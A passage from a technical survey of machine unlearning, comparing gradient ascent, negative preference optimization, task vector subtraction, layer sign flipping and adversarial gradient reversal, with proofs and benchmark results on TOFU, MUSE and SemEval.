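In that example, perfect early stopping would help very slightly. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues prove that in other cases no stopping time helps, because even the first step moves the weight away from its retrained value. Suppose all 100 retained examples share the coordinate and 40 of 50 forgotten ones do, again with λ = 0.1. Deleting the forget set raises the group's share from 140/150 to 100/100, so retraining should raise the weight from 1.702 to 1.746. Ascent with descent lowers it, eventually to 0.853. Their proof covers a stated range of group sizes, not every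 pair of overlapping sets. They have no exact solution for two groups of examples that overlap only partly, but using bounds and numerical calculations they again find a range of cases where the method is certain to do harm.

Further training on the retain set cannot always repair the damage from gradient ascent. In one example, a small non-linear classifier is trained on 14 points at four locations. One location holds four positive points, and two of them are the forget set. A classifier retrained without those two gets 11 of the remaining 12 points right. Under ascent with descent, the two forgotten points cancel the two retained ones at the same location, so the classifier behaves as if the location were empty. It moves to a different boundary, which gets those two retained points wrong and the other 10 right. This boundary is a local minimum, so small steps of ordinary training won't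 move the classifier away from it.

### A test on image classifiers

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues tested whether this matters in larger networks by running ascent on ResNet-9, a small image classifier, trained on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. They scored the results with KLoM, the KL divergence of margins, which Georgiev and colleagues introduced. The margin measures how strongly a network favours the correct class over the others.

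KLoM compares two collections of models. For each image x, the tester records the margin in each of 100 retrained models and each of 100 unlearned ones, which gives two distributions, P and Q. The score is the KL divergence between them:

KLoM(x) = Σ P(v) log(P(v)/Q(v))

The sum runs over the possible margins v. The score is 0 when the two distributions are the same. If both were bell curves of equal width, the score would be 0.5 when their centres were one standard deviation apart and 8 when they were four apart. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues report the 95th percentile because an average could hide a few badly handled images. They need so many models because the scores only stabilised at about 80 models.

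A network that answers at random scores badly on KLoM because a retrained model doesn't answer at random. Checking only whether a model treats forgotten images like unseen ones would miss this failure, since the network treats all images alike.

The experiments used nine forget sets of 10, 100 or 500 images. Some sets were random, and others contained the images that most strongly affected the network's predictions. The experiments tested 35 combinations of step size and running time for pure ascent, and 48 for ascent with descent. Most runs either left the network close to its original state or broke it. On one set of highly influential images, no run showed any sign of unlearning. On a random set, some ascent runs improved the forget score but significantly damaged the network.

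On one set of related images, however, some runs of ascent with descent improved the forget score without breaking the network. Removing 0.2% of the data this way took about 25% as much computation as full retraining. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) also finds, in a theoretical analysis, that ascent can need nearly as much optimisation as retraining to recover the retrained model's features.

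Ascent looked most successful when the forget set was just ten random images. A few runs scored well on the forget set and left the rest of the network intact. But identifying those runs required KLoM scores, which require retrained models. Someone with a real deletion request would have had 35 combinations and no way to tell which had worked. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues call this the "Ascent Forgets Illusion". The good runs did end up close to the retrained models on KLoM, so the illusion is that the method produces such runs reliably.

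An easy dataset can also make a method that does almost nothing look successful. Many of the handwritten digits in MNIST are near-duplicates, and a model retrained without a random tenth of the data barely differs from the original. Testers should therefore measure the gap between the original and retrained models before crediting a method with closing it.

### Why the proof and the failures agree

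One of these papers proves that gradient ascent works and the other that it fails, but they make opposite assumptions about the data. The three-input classifier shows what happens in between. Keep the first two inputs, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and tilt the third towards the first, so that their dot product rises from 0 to 0.6 and then 0.9. In each case, take the ascent step that subtracts the third input's whole term, and measure the angle between the weights and those of the retrained model:

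| Dot product | Angle before the step | Angle after the step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 35° | 0° |
| 0.6 | 19° | 13° |
| 0.9 | 9° | 17° |

With no overlap, the step works perfectly. At an overlap of 0.6, the original weights are (1, 1, 0.5) and the step changes them to (0.625, 1, 0), whereas retraining gives (1, 1, 0). The first two weights should be equal, but the step also removes support that the first input needed. At an overlap of 0.9, the third input is nearly a duplicate of the first, so deleting it should change little, but the full step makes the model worse than doing nothing. The best shorter step only reduces the angle to about 8°.

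The example from *Ascent Fails to Forget* also agrees with the proof when the overlap disappears. If the 49 forgotten examples have a coordinate to themselves, and so are orthogonal to the rest of the data, the original weight is about 1.10 and the retrained weight is 0. Ascent moves the weight in the right direction, and one step of the correct size reaches 0, but someone has to calculate that size. The combined loss has no minimum in this case, so a longer run pushes the weight below zero without limit.

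Real forget sets fall between these cases, and it would help to measure the overlap before starting. Zhao and colleagues propose a score for how much a change aimed at the forget set will alter the model's output on each retained example. On a language model with about a billion weights, their approximate scores had a rank correlation of 0.26 to 0.49 with the disturbance that three unlearning methods caused. The scores are useful as a warning, but they didn't predict the size of the disturbance, and simpler signals such as the example's own loss did about as well.

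### Gradient ascent in language models

Three years before these results, Jang and colleagues applied gradient ascent alone to language models and found that it worked surprisingly well. They tested three sizes of GPT-Neo, a family of open models, on passages known to be fairly easy to extract. They had no retrained model to compare with, so they used text the models had not been trained on to decide when to stop.

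Jang and colleagues measured memorization accuracy and extraction likelihood. Memorization accuracy is the share of tokens in a passage that the model predicts correctly from the text before them. Extraction likelihood is stricter. The model continues the passage from many different starting points, and the score is the share of ten-token runs in its output that also occur in the true continuation. They averaged both scores over 10,000 unseen passages and continued the ascent until the forget set's averages fell below those values. For the largest model, the thresholds were 34.0% for memorization accuracy and 5.5% for extraction likelihood.

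These are the results for 32 forgotten passages, averaged over five random selections:

| Weights in the model | Memorization accuracy | Extraction likelihood | Average on nine language benchmarks | Dialogue score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 125 million | 77.4% → 27.4% | 30.9% → 1.0% | 43.4% → 39.9% | 9.4 → 2.6 |
| 1.3 billion | 92.2% → 30.4% | 67.6% → 1.9% | 49.8% → 49.7% | 11.5 → 8.5 |
| 2.7 billion | 93.4% → 31.0% | 70.4% → 1.6% | 52.3% → 51.9% | 11.5 → 11.1 |

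The largest model lost very little, while the smallest lost most of its ability to hold a conversation. The larger models also needed fewer passes over the forget set.

Taking the target from unseen text is a sensible way to decide when to stop, and it fits the lemma about random forget sets. But the target is an average over ordinary text, while easily extracted passages include software licences and other boilerplate, which a retrained model might still complete because similar text remains in its training data. The final extraction scores of 1% to 2% are also well below the thresholds of about 5%. Unlearning probably lowered the scores of some passages further than retraining would have, but nobody can tell which ones without a retrained model.

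The damage depended heavily on what the model had to forget. In the 1.3-billion-weight model, ten passes over eight excerpts of company email lowered the benchmark average by 0.4 points, while the same treatment with patent text lowered it by 4.5 points. Jang and colleagues noticed that structured text such as email lists and code tended to do less harm than plain English prose, but did not determine why. A plausible explanation is that ordinary prose shares far more with everything else the model needs to know.

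Unlearning 128 passages at once caused substantial damage at every model size. When Jang and colleagues split the same passages into four groups of 32 and unlearned one group at a time, the benchmark average hardly fell. The earlier groups stayed forgotten, and the later ones took fewer steps to unlearn.

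## Keeping the reversal from wrecking the model

Jang and colleagues stopped gradient ascent once the model predicted the forgotten passages no better than unseen text. If ascent continues much longer, a language model can lose the ability to write coherent text. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) call this catastrophic collapse in *Negative Preference Optimization*. In their experiments, the model's performance on everything else soon fell to zero and its answers turned into gibberish.

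### Why ascent runs away

A language model calculates a raw score, called a logit, for every possible next token. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + …)

The loss on the correct token y is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the model assigns to y. Its gradient is p_y − 1 with respect to the logit of y, and pᵢ with respect to the logit of any other token i. Ordinary training pushes p_y toward 1, so the gradient approaches 0 and training slows down by itself.

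Ascent instead speeds up as it lowers p_y, the probability of the correct token. When p_y is 0.9, the gradient on that token's logit has size 0.1. At 0.01 the size is 0.99, and at one in a million it is almost 1. Ascent therefore pushes hardest on tokens it has already made improbable, and because the loss has no upper limit, it doesn't stop on its own.

Zhang and colleagues do this calculation for a classifier with one list of weights per class. Ignoring sign, the gradient for the correct class is (1 − p_y)x, where x is the input and p_y is the probability the model gives that class. Once the model has forgotten an example, p_y is near 0, so every further step moves the weights by about ηx, where η is the learning rate. For a two-class version with nearly orthogonal forget examples, they prove that the distance from the original weights grows in proportion to the number of steps.

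In *Stable Forgetting*, Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to networks with many layers. They prove that if the forget loss grows without limit, the logits do too. The last layer produces the logits by multiplying activations by weights, so if the activations stay bounded, the weights must grow without limit. If the activations are not bounded, the gradient becomes arbitrarily large at some steps. The growth can then spread to earlier layers. The theorems cover ascent alone, but Garg and colleagues also measured runaway weight growth when they added descent on the retain set. The weights grew much more in the feedforward layers, which process each token separately, than in the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens.

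### Negative preference optimization

Negative preference optimization (NPO) puts a brake on ascent. Zhang and colleagues derived it from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on pairs of answers, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. For any answer, let r be the probability that the current model gives it, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The DPO loss for a pair is

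−(1/β) log σ(β log r₁ − β log r₂)

where r₁ belongs to the preferred answer, r₂ to the rejected one, β is a positive number that the user chooses, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). A forget set contains answers to avoid but no preferred alternatives. Zhang and colleagues therefore drop the r₁ term and double the constant:

−(2/β) log σ(−β log r) = (2/β) log(1 + r^β)

The two sides are equal because e^(β log r) is r^β. This loss falls as the answer becomes less likely, but it cannot fall below 0. By the chain rule, its gradient is

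[2r^β / (1 + r^β)] × ∇ log p

where p is the current model's probability for the whole answer. The part after the multiplication sign is what gradient ascent uses, since lowering log p is the same as raising the loss. The part in brackets is a weight that shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. With β = 0.1, it takes these values:

| Probability of the answer | r^0.1 | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
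| Same as at the start | 1 | 1 |
| 100 times lower | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| 10²⁰ times lower | 0.01 | 0.02 |

A factor of 10²⁰ is less extreme than it looks, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A 20-token answer becomes that much less likely when each token becomes ten times less likely, but a 100-token answer needs only a 37% drop per token, so NPO's updates shrink much sooner on long answers.

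As β approaches 0, r^β approaches 1 for any r, so the weight approaches 1 and NPO becomes ordinary gradient ascent. A larger β slows the updates sooner. For the two-class model, Zhang and colleagues prove that the distance NPO moves the model's weights grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. This is far slower than under gradient ascent, but the distance still grows without limit.

### How NPO performed

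Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning. TOFU contains 200 invented authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. No other training data mentions these authors, so researchers can make a retrained model with little compute by fine-tuning the same base model on only the authors it should keep. The standard tasks remove 1%, 5% or 10% of the 200 authors.

TOFU measures forget quality with a statistical test that compares the outputs of the unlearned and retrained models on the forget set. The score is the test's p-value, and Zhang and colleagues count anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. A pass means only that the test found no clear difference, which is more likely on the 1% task because it has just 40 questions.

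On a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights, ascent reached its best forget quality on the 1% task at the sixth step and then deteriorated rapidly. Only NPO methods passed the 5% task. On the 10% task, only NPO with an added retain loss passed while keeping most of the model's utility, TOFU's measure of how well it still answers other questions. With a heavily weighted retain loss, NPO could forget even 90% of the authors. Zhang and colleagues compared the methods at the point where each had its best forget quality, and finding that point requires a retrained model. But NPO's forget quality levelled off after several passes, so the exact stopping point mattered less than for ascent.

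Later tests found more damage. Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, ran NPO without a retain loss on the 5% task, and the model's utility fell from 0.76 to 0.11.

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, saw a different problem, which they call reference model bias. NPO compares each answer with the original model's probability for it, so r is 1 for every answer at the start. NPO therefore begins by giving the same weight to an answer that the model knows by heart as to one that it barely knows. Their alternative, SimNPO, needs no original model for comparison. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives its loss as

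−(2/β) log σ(−β × (average log p per token) − γ)

where γ is an adjustable margin. Averaging over tokens also stops long answers from easing the brake on too early. Fan and colleagues reported that SimNPO outperformed NPO on TOFU and two other benchmarks.

More recent comparisons on TOFU disagree. Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, ran the 10% task on a Llama 3.2 model with a billion weights, using the shared toolkit from *OpenUnlearning* (2025). BLADE is their own method:

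| Model | Utility | Probability of the forgotten answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrained | 0.591 | 0.116 |
| Ascent | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Ascent with descent | 0.435 | 0.047 |
| NPO | 0.393 | 0.213 |
| SimNPO | 0.597 | 0.842 |
| BLADE | 0.593 | 0.009 |

SimNPO kept the model intact mainly because it removed so little. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern on the 10% task with an 8-billion-weight model and a retain loss. NPO matched the retrained model's forgetting score of 0.57, with a utility of 0.70 against 0.75. SimNPO's forgetting score was only 0.18.

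The ranking changes with the data. MUSE, another benchmark, tests how well models forget the Harry Potter books or a set of BBC articles. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues found that SimNPO nearly eliminated word-for-word recall of the books and damaged the model slightly less than NPO did. On the BBC articles, SimNPO left far more recall than NPO did. Settings may account for some of these differences, and a good result on one dataset is weak evidence that a method will work on another.

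The combined score used to evaluate BLADE rewards excessive forgetting. BLADE scored 0.803 against the retrained model's 0.677, even though it made the forgotten answers much less likely than the retrained model did.

### Where the probability goes

Probabilities must add up to 1, so lowering the probability of one answer raises the probability of at least one other. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) shows that much of the displaced probability goes to whichever alternative the model already favoured. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect.

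Suppose a model is about to answer a question about an author called Hsiao, and considers four first words. Someone applies ascent to "Hsiao", the first word of the answer to forget. Each step lowers its logit by η(1 − p) and raises every other logit by η times that word's own probability. With η = 2, and assuming that the logits can move freely, the probabilities change like this:

| Steps | Hsiao | She | Her | Unfortunately |
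| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60% | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| 1 | 31.4% | 48.0% | 14.2% | 6.4% |
| 2 | 5.0% | 78.6% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 94.8% | 3.8% | 1.3% |

"She" gains probability at every step because it started as the strongest alternative. "Her" and "Unfortunately" gain at first, then lose. Ren and Sutherland find that the squeeze is worst when the target is already unlikely, which is when plain gradient ascent still pushes the target down at full strength.

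The effect appeared in small language models trained with DPO, which also makes some answers less likely. The log-probability of the text made of the model's top choices rose from −113 to −63, while nearly every other tracked answer became less likely. A model that concentrates on so few choices may start to repeat phrases.

After unlearning, the answer a model favours instead is often the same fact in other words. Li and colleagues asked a TOFU model which language Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in. The original answer was "Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience". After NPO, it was "She mainly writes in English." The probability of the original wording had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06 and the word overlap score from 1.00 to 0.20, so the unlearning appeared successful on both measures.

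Other answers showed the same pattern. An AI judge rated the NPO model's answers as considerably closer in meaning to the originals than the retrained model's answers were. Likely rephrasings gained probability under both methods, but they kept it under NPO and lost it under ascent when the model broke down. *ReLearn* (2025) describes a similar sequence, in which probability moves first to the next most likely token and then, if unlearning continues, to random ones.

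As a remedy, Li and colleagues sample the model's own confident answers and add them to the forget set. On the 10% task with the billion-weight model, this raised utility from 0.58 to 0.63 with about the same forgetting score as NPO. The method requires generating extra answers and can cover only the rephrasings in the sample. Relearning tests are needed to check whether NPO removes the underlying knowledge or only suppresses it.

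### Other controls and what they cost

A retain loss is the most common safeguard, and it is close to essential on long texts. On MUSE, Zhou and colleagues found that without one, gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO all wiped out nearly everything the model should have kept. When NPO was run with a retain loss, the model's score on what it should have kept fell from 55 to 42 for the BBC articles, but from 69 to 11 for the books.

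The retain loss can also improve forgetting. Zhang and colleagues raised its weight from 0 to 5 on the 10% TOFU task. Utility rose throughout, while forget quality rose until the weight reached about 2 and then fell. They suspect that the retain loss preserves the usual form of an answer while NPO removes the particular facts, so the model gives a fluent but wrong answer, as a retrained model would.

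The choice of retain data also matters. Yao, Chien and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning of Pre-trained Large Language Models*, removed 2,000 code files from a model. Its score on a programming benchmark fell from 16.5% to 2.4% when they added descent on other code, but only to 14.6% when they added descent on general text. In general, though, adding descent on other code made the method less sensitive to its settings.

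A KL penalty trains the model to keep its original probabilities on the retain set by adding the KL divergence between the current and original models' predictions to the loss. A retain loss uses only the token that comes next in the text, whereas the KL penalty also preserves the probabilities of all the alternatives. In the code test, the programming score was 14.6% with a KL penalty on other code. The penalty requires running the original model as well or storing its predictions, and it also preserves any errors the original model makes.

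Smaller steps on the forget set leave time to repair damage by training on the retain set. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues take several quick steps on the retain set before each small forgetting step. They also increase the weight on retention whenever the retain loss exceeds a set limit, then reduce that weight slowly. On the Harry Potter task, switching off this weight adjustment cut the combined score from 0.823 to 0.233, while leaving out the quick retain-set steps cut it only to 0.819. Their method took about 1.5 to 2 times as long to train as most other methods.

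Their forget loss also stops pushing on a token once the model's uncertainty about it reaches a chosen fraction of the maximum. When they went back to plain gradient ascent, the combined score fell to 0.160, even with all the other safeguards in place. But high uncertainty is the wrong target for ordinary phrases, which a retrained model would still predict well.

Bounded adapters limit the weights directly. An adapter leaves the original weights W₀ frozen and adds a small trainable change, the product of two thin matrices A and Bᵀ. Garg and colleagues pass every entry of that product through a bounded function such as tanh or a sine:

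W = W₀ + φ(ABᵀ)

Passing the change through a tanh, φ, limits every entry to at most 1 in size, however long the ascent runs. Applying φ to the original weights W₀ as well would destroy what the model learned in its original training. On TOFU, the method's forget quality was orders of magnitude higher than that of other adapter methods, but forget quality is a p-value, which can change that much without a similar change in the model. The bound limits only the size of the change and doesn't ensure that it affects the right knowledge.

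A drawback of using adapters for deletion is that anyone who can switch the adapter off gets the original model back. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues consider this useful for undoing mistakes, but someone who has promised a deletion has to merge the adapter into the weights and destroy the old copy.

Token selection restricts the forgetting to the words that carry the information. In a sentence about where someone was born, the model may need to forget only the name of the city. Zhou and colleagues had ChatGPT pick out such words, or hid each word in turn and checked whether a small language model could predict it. They treated predictable words as general language to keep.

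Applying NPO only to the selected words still reduced the model's utility by 74% on the 5% TOFU task, because the loss on the other words rose as well. Zhou and colleagues therefore added ordinary training on the general words and replaced NPO with a loss that lowers only the selected tokens' logits. On the 10% task, the model then kept 70% of its utility. Labelling took minutes for TOFU and a few hours for MUSE. On the BBC articles, the model still recalled many more facts than the retrained one.

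### Signs of damage during a run

Someone reading a few sample answers during a run will probably notice repetition first. After ascent, one of Li and colleagues' models answered a question about an author's parents by repeating the word "always". Automatic scores can miss this kind of failure completely. Li and colleagues used three forgetting scores, and all three were 0, the best possible result.

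A drop in accuracy on retained data usually shows up next. Besides general knowledge, it helps to test material close to the forget set, such as other authors in TOFU, where the damage may start.

By the time the forget loss is far above the loss on unseen text of the same kind, the run has gone too far. The comparison is cheap enough to make from the start. Yao and colleagues used it to estimate how a retrained model would perform. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token:

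| Text to forget | Original model | Unseen text of the same kind | After ascent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 scientific papers | 3.65 | 3.69 | 3.70 |
| 2,000 code files | 2.40 | 3.42 | 3.53 |
| 100 books | 7.62 | 10.11 | 9.64 |

Forgetting the papers required almost no change, but forgetting the code required a lot. Gradient ascent that stopped near these targets did little harm to the model's general performance. Its average score on four benchmarks was 45.5% before it forgot the code and 45.4% after.

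Even so, the forgetting was uneven, although perplexity was about the same on the forgotten code as on unseen code. The model still predicted 78% of the tokens in the forgotten code correctly, compared with 73% in unseen code, so it must have been more wrong on the tokens it missed. Gradient ascent would produce this pattern if it kept lowering the probability of tokens that were already improbable.

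### Forgetting at the expense of ability

A 2025 competition shows how easily a damaged model can get a high forgetting score. In *SemEval-2025 Task 4*, Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025) trained two models to memorise invented stories, invented personal details and real biographies. Entrants' code then had to remove about half of these documents from the models. The final score averaged three parts: forgetting and retention on these documents, resistance to membership inference, and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects on which guessing scores about 25%.

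A team called SHA256 got the highest final score mentioned in the results for the 7-billion-weight model, 0.711. It scored 0.964 on the documents and 0.894 on membership inference, but the model's MMLU accuracy fell from 49.4% to 27.5% after unlearning. The organisers had set a minimum of 37.1% to exclude such results, so they disqualified the entry.

The winner, AILS-NTUA, scored 0.706. It trained adapters with gradient ascent on small portions of the forget set and descent on a larger amount of retained data. Its MMLU accuracy still fell to 44.3%, and the model produced garbage tokens for some prompts. The runner-up kept 47.1% on MMLU and scored higher on the documents, but scored only 0.048 out of 1 on membership inference. Most entries finished above the MMLU minimum, and the organisers suspect that teams deliberately stopped unlearning just before accuracy fell that far.

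*NEKO at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Lai and Chen, 2025) combines gradient ascent with a KL penalty. In the contest for the billion-parameter model, Lai and Chen made the model forget effectively, but they struggled to preserve its abilities. MMLU could hardly measure such damage, because this model had scored close to chance before unlearning. The organisers set no minimum MMLU score for it, and the team SHA256 came second.

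## Aiming at a representation in weights or activations

Gradient ascent and NPO make a model worse at predicting particular texts by changing the weights in whatever way does that fastest. Other methods identify something the model has encoded, either as a direction in its weights or as a pattern in its activations, and try to cancel it. Unlike gradient ascent, several of these methods have a natural stopping point.

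### Subtracting a task vector

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, begin by making the problem worse. They fine-tune a copy of the model on the behaviour they want to remove, such as toxic writing, and record how much each weight changes. This list of changes is the task vector:

τ = θ_tuned − θ_original

Here θ stands for all the weights. They then subtract a multiple of the task vector from the original model:

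θ_new = θ_original − λτ

If fine-tuning raises a weight from 0.50 to 0.53, the edited model has 0.47 in that place when λ is 1.

The model trained on the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 shows why subtracting a task vector does not diverge. It learned w = 4, the mean of its data, and would have learned 2 without the 10. Fine-tuning it on the 10 alone is ordinary gradient descent, so the updates shrink as w approaches 10 and training stops there. The task vector is 10 − 4 = 6, and subtracting a third of it gives 2, the same as the retrained model. Gradient ascent moves w away from 10 in steps that keep growing, but this method moves it away only once, by a known amount.

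The method still requires choosing λ. In this example, λ = 1/2 gives 1 and λ = 1 gives −2, both of which overshoot. Once the task vector exists, trying another value takes only a subtraction, so testing many values is easy. Ilharco and colleagues chose λ using held-out validation data.

They tested the method on CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions, using eight tasks such as recognising cars, traffic signs and satellite images. Accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, showed how much damage the edit did elsewhere. They also edited GPT-2 Large, an early language model, with a vector from fine-tuning on toxic online comments, and ran a toxicity detector on a thousand of its outputs. These are the results for GPT-2 Large and the largest CLIP model:

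| Change to the model | CLIP: the eight tasks | CLIP: ImageNet | GPT-2: toxic outputs | GPT-2: perplexity on ordinary text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 64.8% | 75.5% | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuning on the unwanted task | 94.0% | 72.6% | 57% | 16.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 3.9% | 16.3% | 0.0% | over 10¹⁰ |
| Random vector of the same size | 60.9% | 72.9% | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Subtracting the task vector | 19.0% | 72.9% | 0.8% | 16.9 |

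The random vector did little, so the direction of the task vector matters and not just its size. Fine-tuning GPT-2 on non-toxic comments still left 1.8% of outputs toxic and raised perplexity more than subtracting the task vector did. CLIP scored 19.0% on average over the eight image tasks, where guessing would score about 5%, so it kept some of the ability it was supposed to lose. Gradient ascent left no outputs that the detector classified as toxic, but only by destroying the language model, and the average toxicity score of the outputs rose from 0.06 to 0.45.

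Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors for different tasks are usually close to orthogonal, which would explain why subtracting one did little harm to ImageNet accuracy. The exceptions were related tasks, such as reading handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs. Subtracting the vector for one of these tasks is likely to damage the others, for the same reason that gradient ascent damages retained examples that overlap with the forget set.

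A later paper, *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025), supports this with a proof about transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on simplified two-class tasks that each depend on one distinctive pattern. It proves that subtraction can make a model unlearn one task while keeping another if the two are unrelated or contradictory. The guarantee does not cover tasks that support each other, which are the tasks an edit is most likely to harm.

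The original method works only between models with the same architecture, and Ilharco and colleagues used only copies of the same pre-trained model. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) carries the subtraction over from one image model to another. Over 240 combinations of models and tasks, it had these average effects:

| λ | Loss on the unwanted task | Loss on CIFAR-100 | Loss on ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
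| 0.5 | 23.0 points | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 35.2 points | 4.5 | 6.7 |

Doubling λ removed another 12.2 points of the unwanted ability, but the drop in ImageNet accuracy roughly quadrupled. In a narrower test on four models that responded well to the method, accuracy on the unwanted task and on the controls fell together once λ passed 1, so raising it further only degraded the model. Subtraction does not keep damaging the model on its own, but someone who keeps raising λ to get a better forgetting score can still ruin it.

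The task vector can also contain more than intended. Fine-tuning on toxic comments teaches a model to write short, informal messages as well as hostile ones, and subtracting the vector reverses all of it. Anyone who keeps the vector can add it back and recover the original model, so a promise to delete the information has to cover the vector too.

### Flipping the sign of a layer

A much cruder reversal, *NoT* (Khalil, Brunswic and colleagues, 2025), multiplies every weight in one layer, usually the first, by −1. It was designed for federated learning, in which several participants train a shared model on data that stays on their own computers. When a participant withdraws, the server has no forget set to work with, so it flips the layer's signs, and the remaining participants then fine-tune the model on their own data.

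The flip is meant to make fine-tuning change more of the network. It removes no information by itself, because multiplying by −1 again restores the old weights exactly. Fine-tuning alone changes little, because a fully trained network has small gradients on the retain set. After the flip, the later layers receive signals they were not trained to use, so the loss jumps. The resulting large gradients reshape those layers without the forget set.

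Random weights would also raise the loss, but the network would take longer to recover. For example, a unit in the first layer might subtract one pixel's brightness from its right-hand neighbour's and output zero if the result is negative. It responds where an image goes from dark to light. With its weights flipped, it responds where an image goes from light to dark, so it still detects edges and the later layers can learn to use it again. Khalil and colleagues prove that a flipped layer stays useful in this sense for certain kinds of unit. For ReLU units like this one, they only conjecture that it approximately does.

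They compared NoT with retraining when one of ten participants left. In the membership inference column, 50% means that the test could do no better than guess:

| Dataset and procedure | Accuracy on forgotten images | Accuracy on test images | Membership inference | Computation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caltech-101, retrained | 48.3% | 48.0% | 49.7% | 100% |
| Caltech-101, fine-tuning alone | 94.2% | 48.8% | 73.8% | 93% |
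| Caltech-101, NoT | 50.8% | 47.8% | 50.1% | 46% |
| CIFAR-100, retrained | 60.0% | 60.7% | 50.3% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100, fine-tuning alone | 88.8% | 60.4% | 64.3% | 99% |
| CIFAR-100, NoT | 72.0% | 62.0% | 55.2% | 83% |

On Caltech-101, with a vision transformer, NoT came close to the retrained model using less than half the computation. On CIFAR-100, with a ResNet-18, it saved only 17% of the computation and left the model 12 points too accurate on the forgotten images. With a smaller network on the same dataset, it saved about 4%. The method doesn't need the forget set, but it needs the whole retain set and a long period of training, which many people turn to unlearning to avoid.

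The choice of layer also matters. Flipping several layers slowed recovery. Flipping a convolution layer and the normalisation layer right after it has no effect, because the two sign changes cancel. On the vision transformer, adding noise to the chosen layer or giving it new random weights did about as well as fine-tuning alone.

### Reversing a classifier's gradient

A concept such as gender has no forget set, because almost every text about a person carries some trace of it. Gradient reversal works on the activations instead. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) introduced this method to help networks trained on one kind of image, such as synthetic pictures, work on another, such as photographs.

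Their network has three parts. An encoder turns each input into activations, and a task head uses the activations to give an answer. An extra classifier, the adversary, tries to tell from the same activations which kind of image the network received. To remove a concept, someone trains the adversary to read that concept instead. With L_task for the task head's loss and L_concept for the adversary's, each training step makes three updates:

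encoder: w ← w − η(∇L_task − λ∇L_concept)

task head: w ← w − η∇L_task

adversary: w ← w − η∇L_concept

In each line, w stands for that part's own weights and ∇ for the gradient with respect to them. The adversary learns to read the concept from the activations by ordinary gradient descent. The encoder receives the adversary's gradient with its sign flipped, so it learns to make the concept harder for the adversary to read, while also learning to help the task head. λ controls the strength of the reversal. In code, this needs only a small extra layer between the encoder and the adversary, which passes activations forward unchanged and multiplies gradients by −λ on the way back.

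Training aims for a saddle point, where the adversary has the lowest loss it can reach on the current activations, and the encoder and task head cannot lower their objective, L_task − λL_concept, with the adversary fixed. Ideally, the adversary can then only guess. For a concept with two equally common values, that means 50% accuracy and a loss of log 2, or about 0.69.

### A fresh classifier reads what the adversary missed

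Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether a concept is gone once the adversary can only guess at it. They trained encoders to predict whether a tweet's emoji were positive or negative, or whether the tweet mentioned another user. These tasks have little to do with demographics. They used gradient reversal to hide the race, gender or age of the tweet's author. The race labels came from a model that used location and dialect, so they are only a rough proxy.

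During training, the adversary's accuracy fell to about 50% and stayed there. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on its activations. In the emoji task, the adversary's accuracy on race was 49.0%, but the new classifier reached 56.0%, with the same architecture and the same data. On tweets that had played no part in the training, it reached 59.7%. The other combinations gave similar results:

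| Task and hidden attribute | New classifier, no adversary in training | New classifier, after gradient reversal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emoji, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Gradient reversal removed some of the information, but very little for gender and age. Anyone relying on the adversary's score would have concluded that all four attributes were gone.

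That score is misleading because, by the definition of guardedness, a concept is gone only if the best classifier in the allowed set does no better than a constant answer. The adversary is one classifier in that set, and its loss can be far higher than the best one's, so raising it guarantees nothing about the best classifier.

Suppose an adversary has learned to predict gender from the first activation. The encoder can make that activation the same for everyone and store gender in the second one instead. The adversary's accuracy drops to 50%, although the representation still encodes gender. If the adversary then learns to use the second activation, the encoder can move gender again. A new classifier trained on the frozen encoder can learn to predict gender more easily because the encoder no longer changes during training.

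A stronger adversary helps a little. Elazar and Goldberg tried adversaries up to 27 times as wide, increased λ, and trained several adversaries at once. Five adversaries lowered the new classifier's accuracy on race from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten, the network could not learn the emoji task at all. Periodically resetting the adversary's weights did not help. No setting worked best in every case, and none hid an attribute completely.

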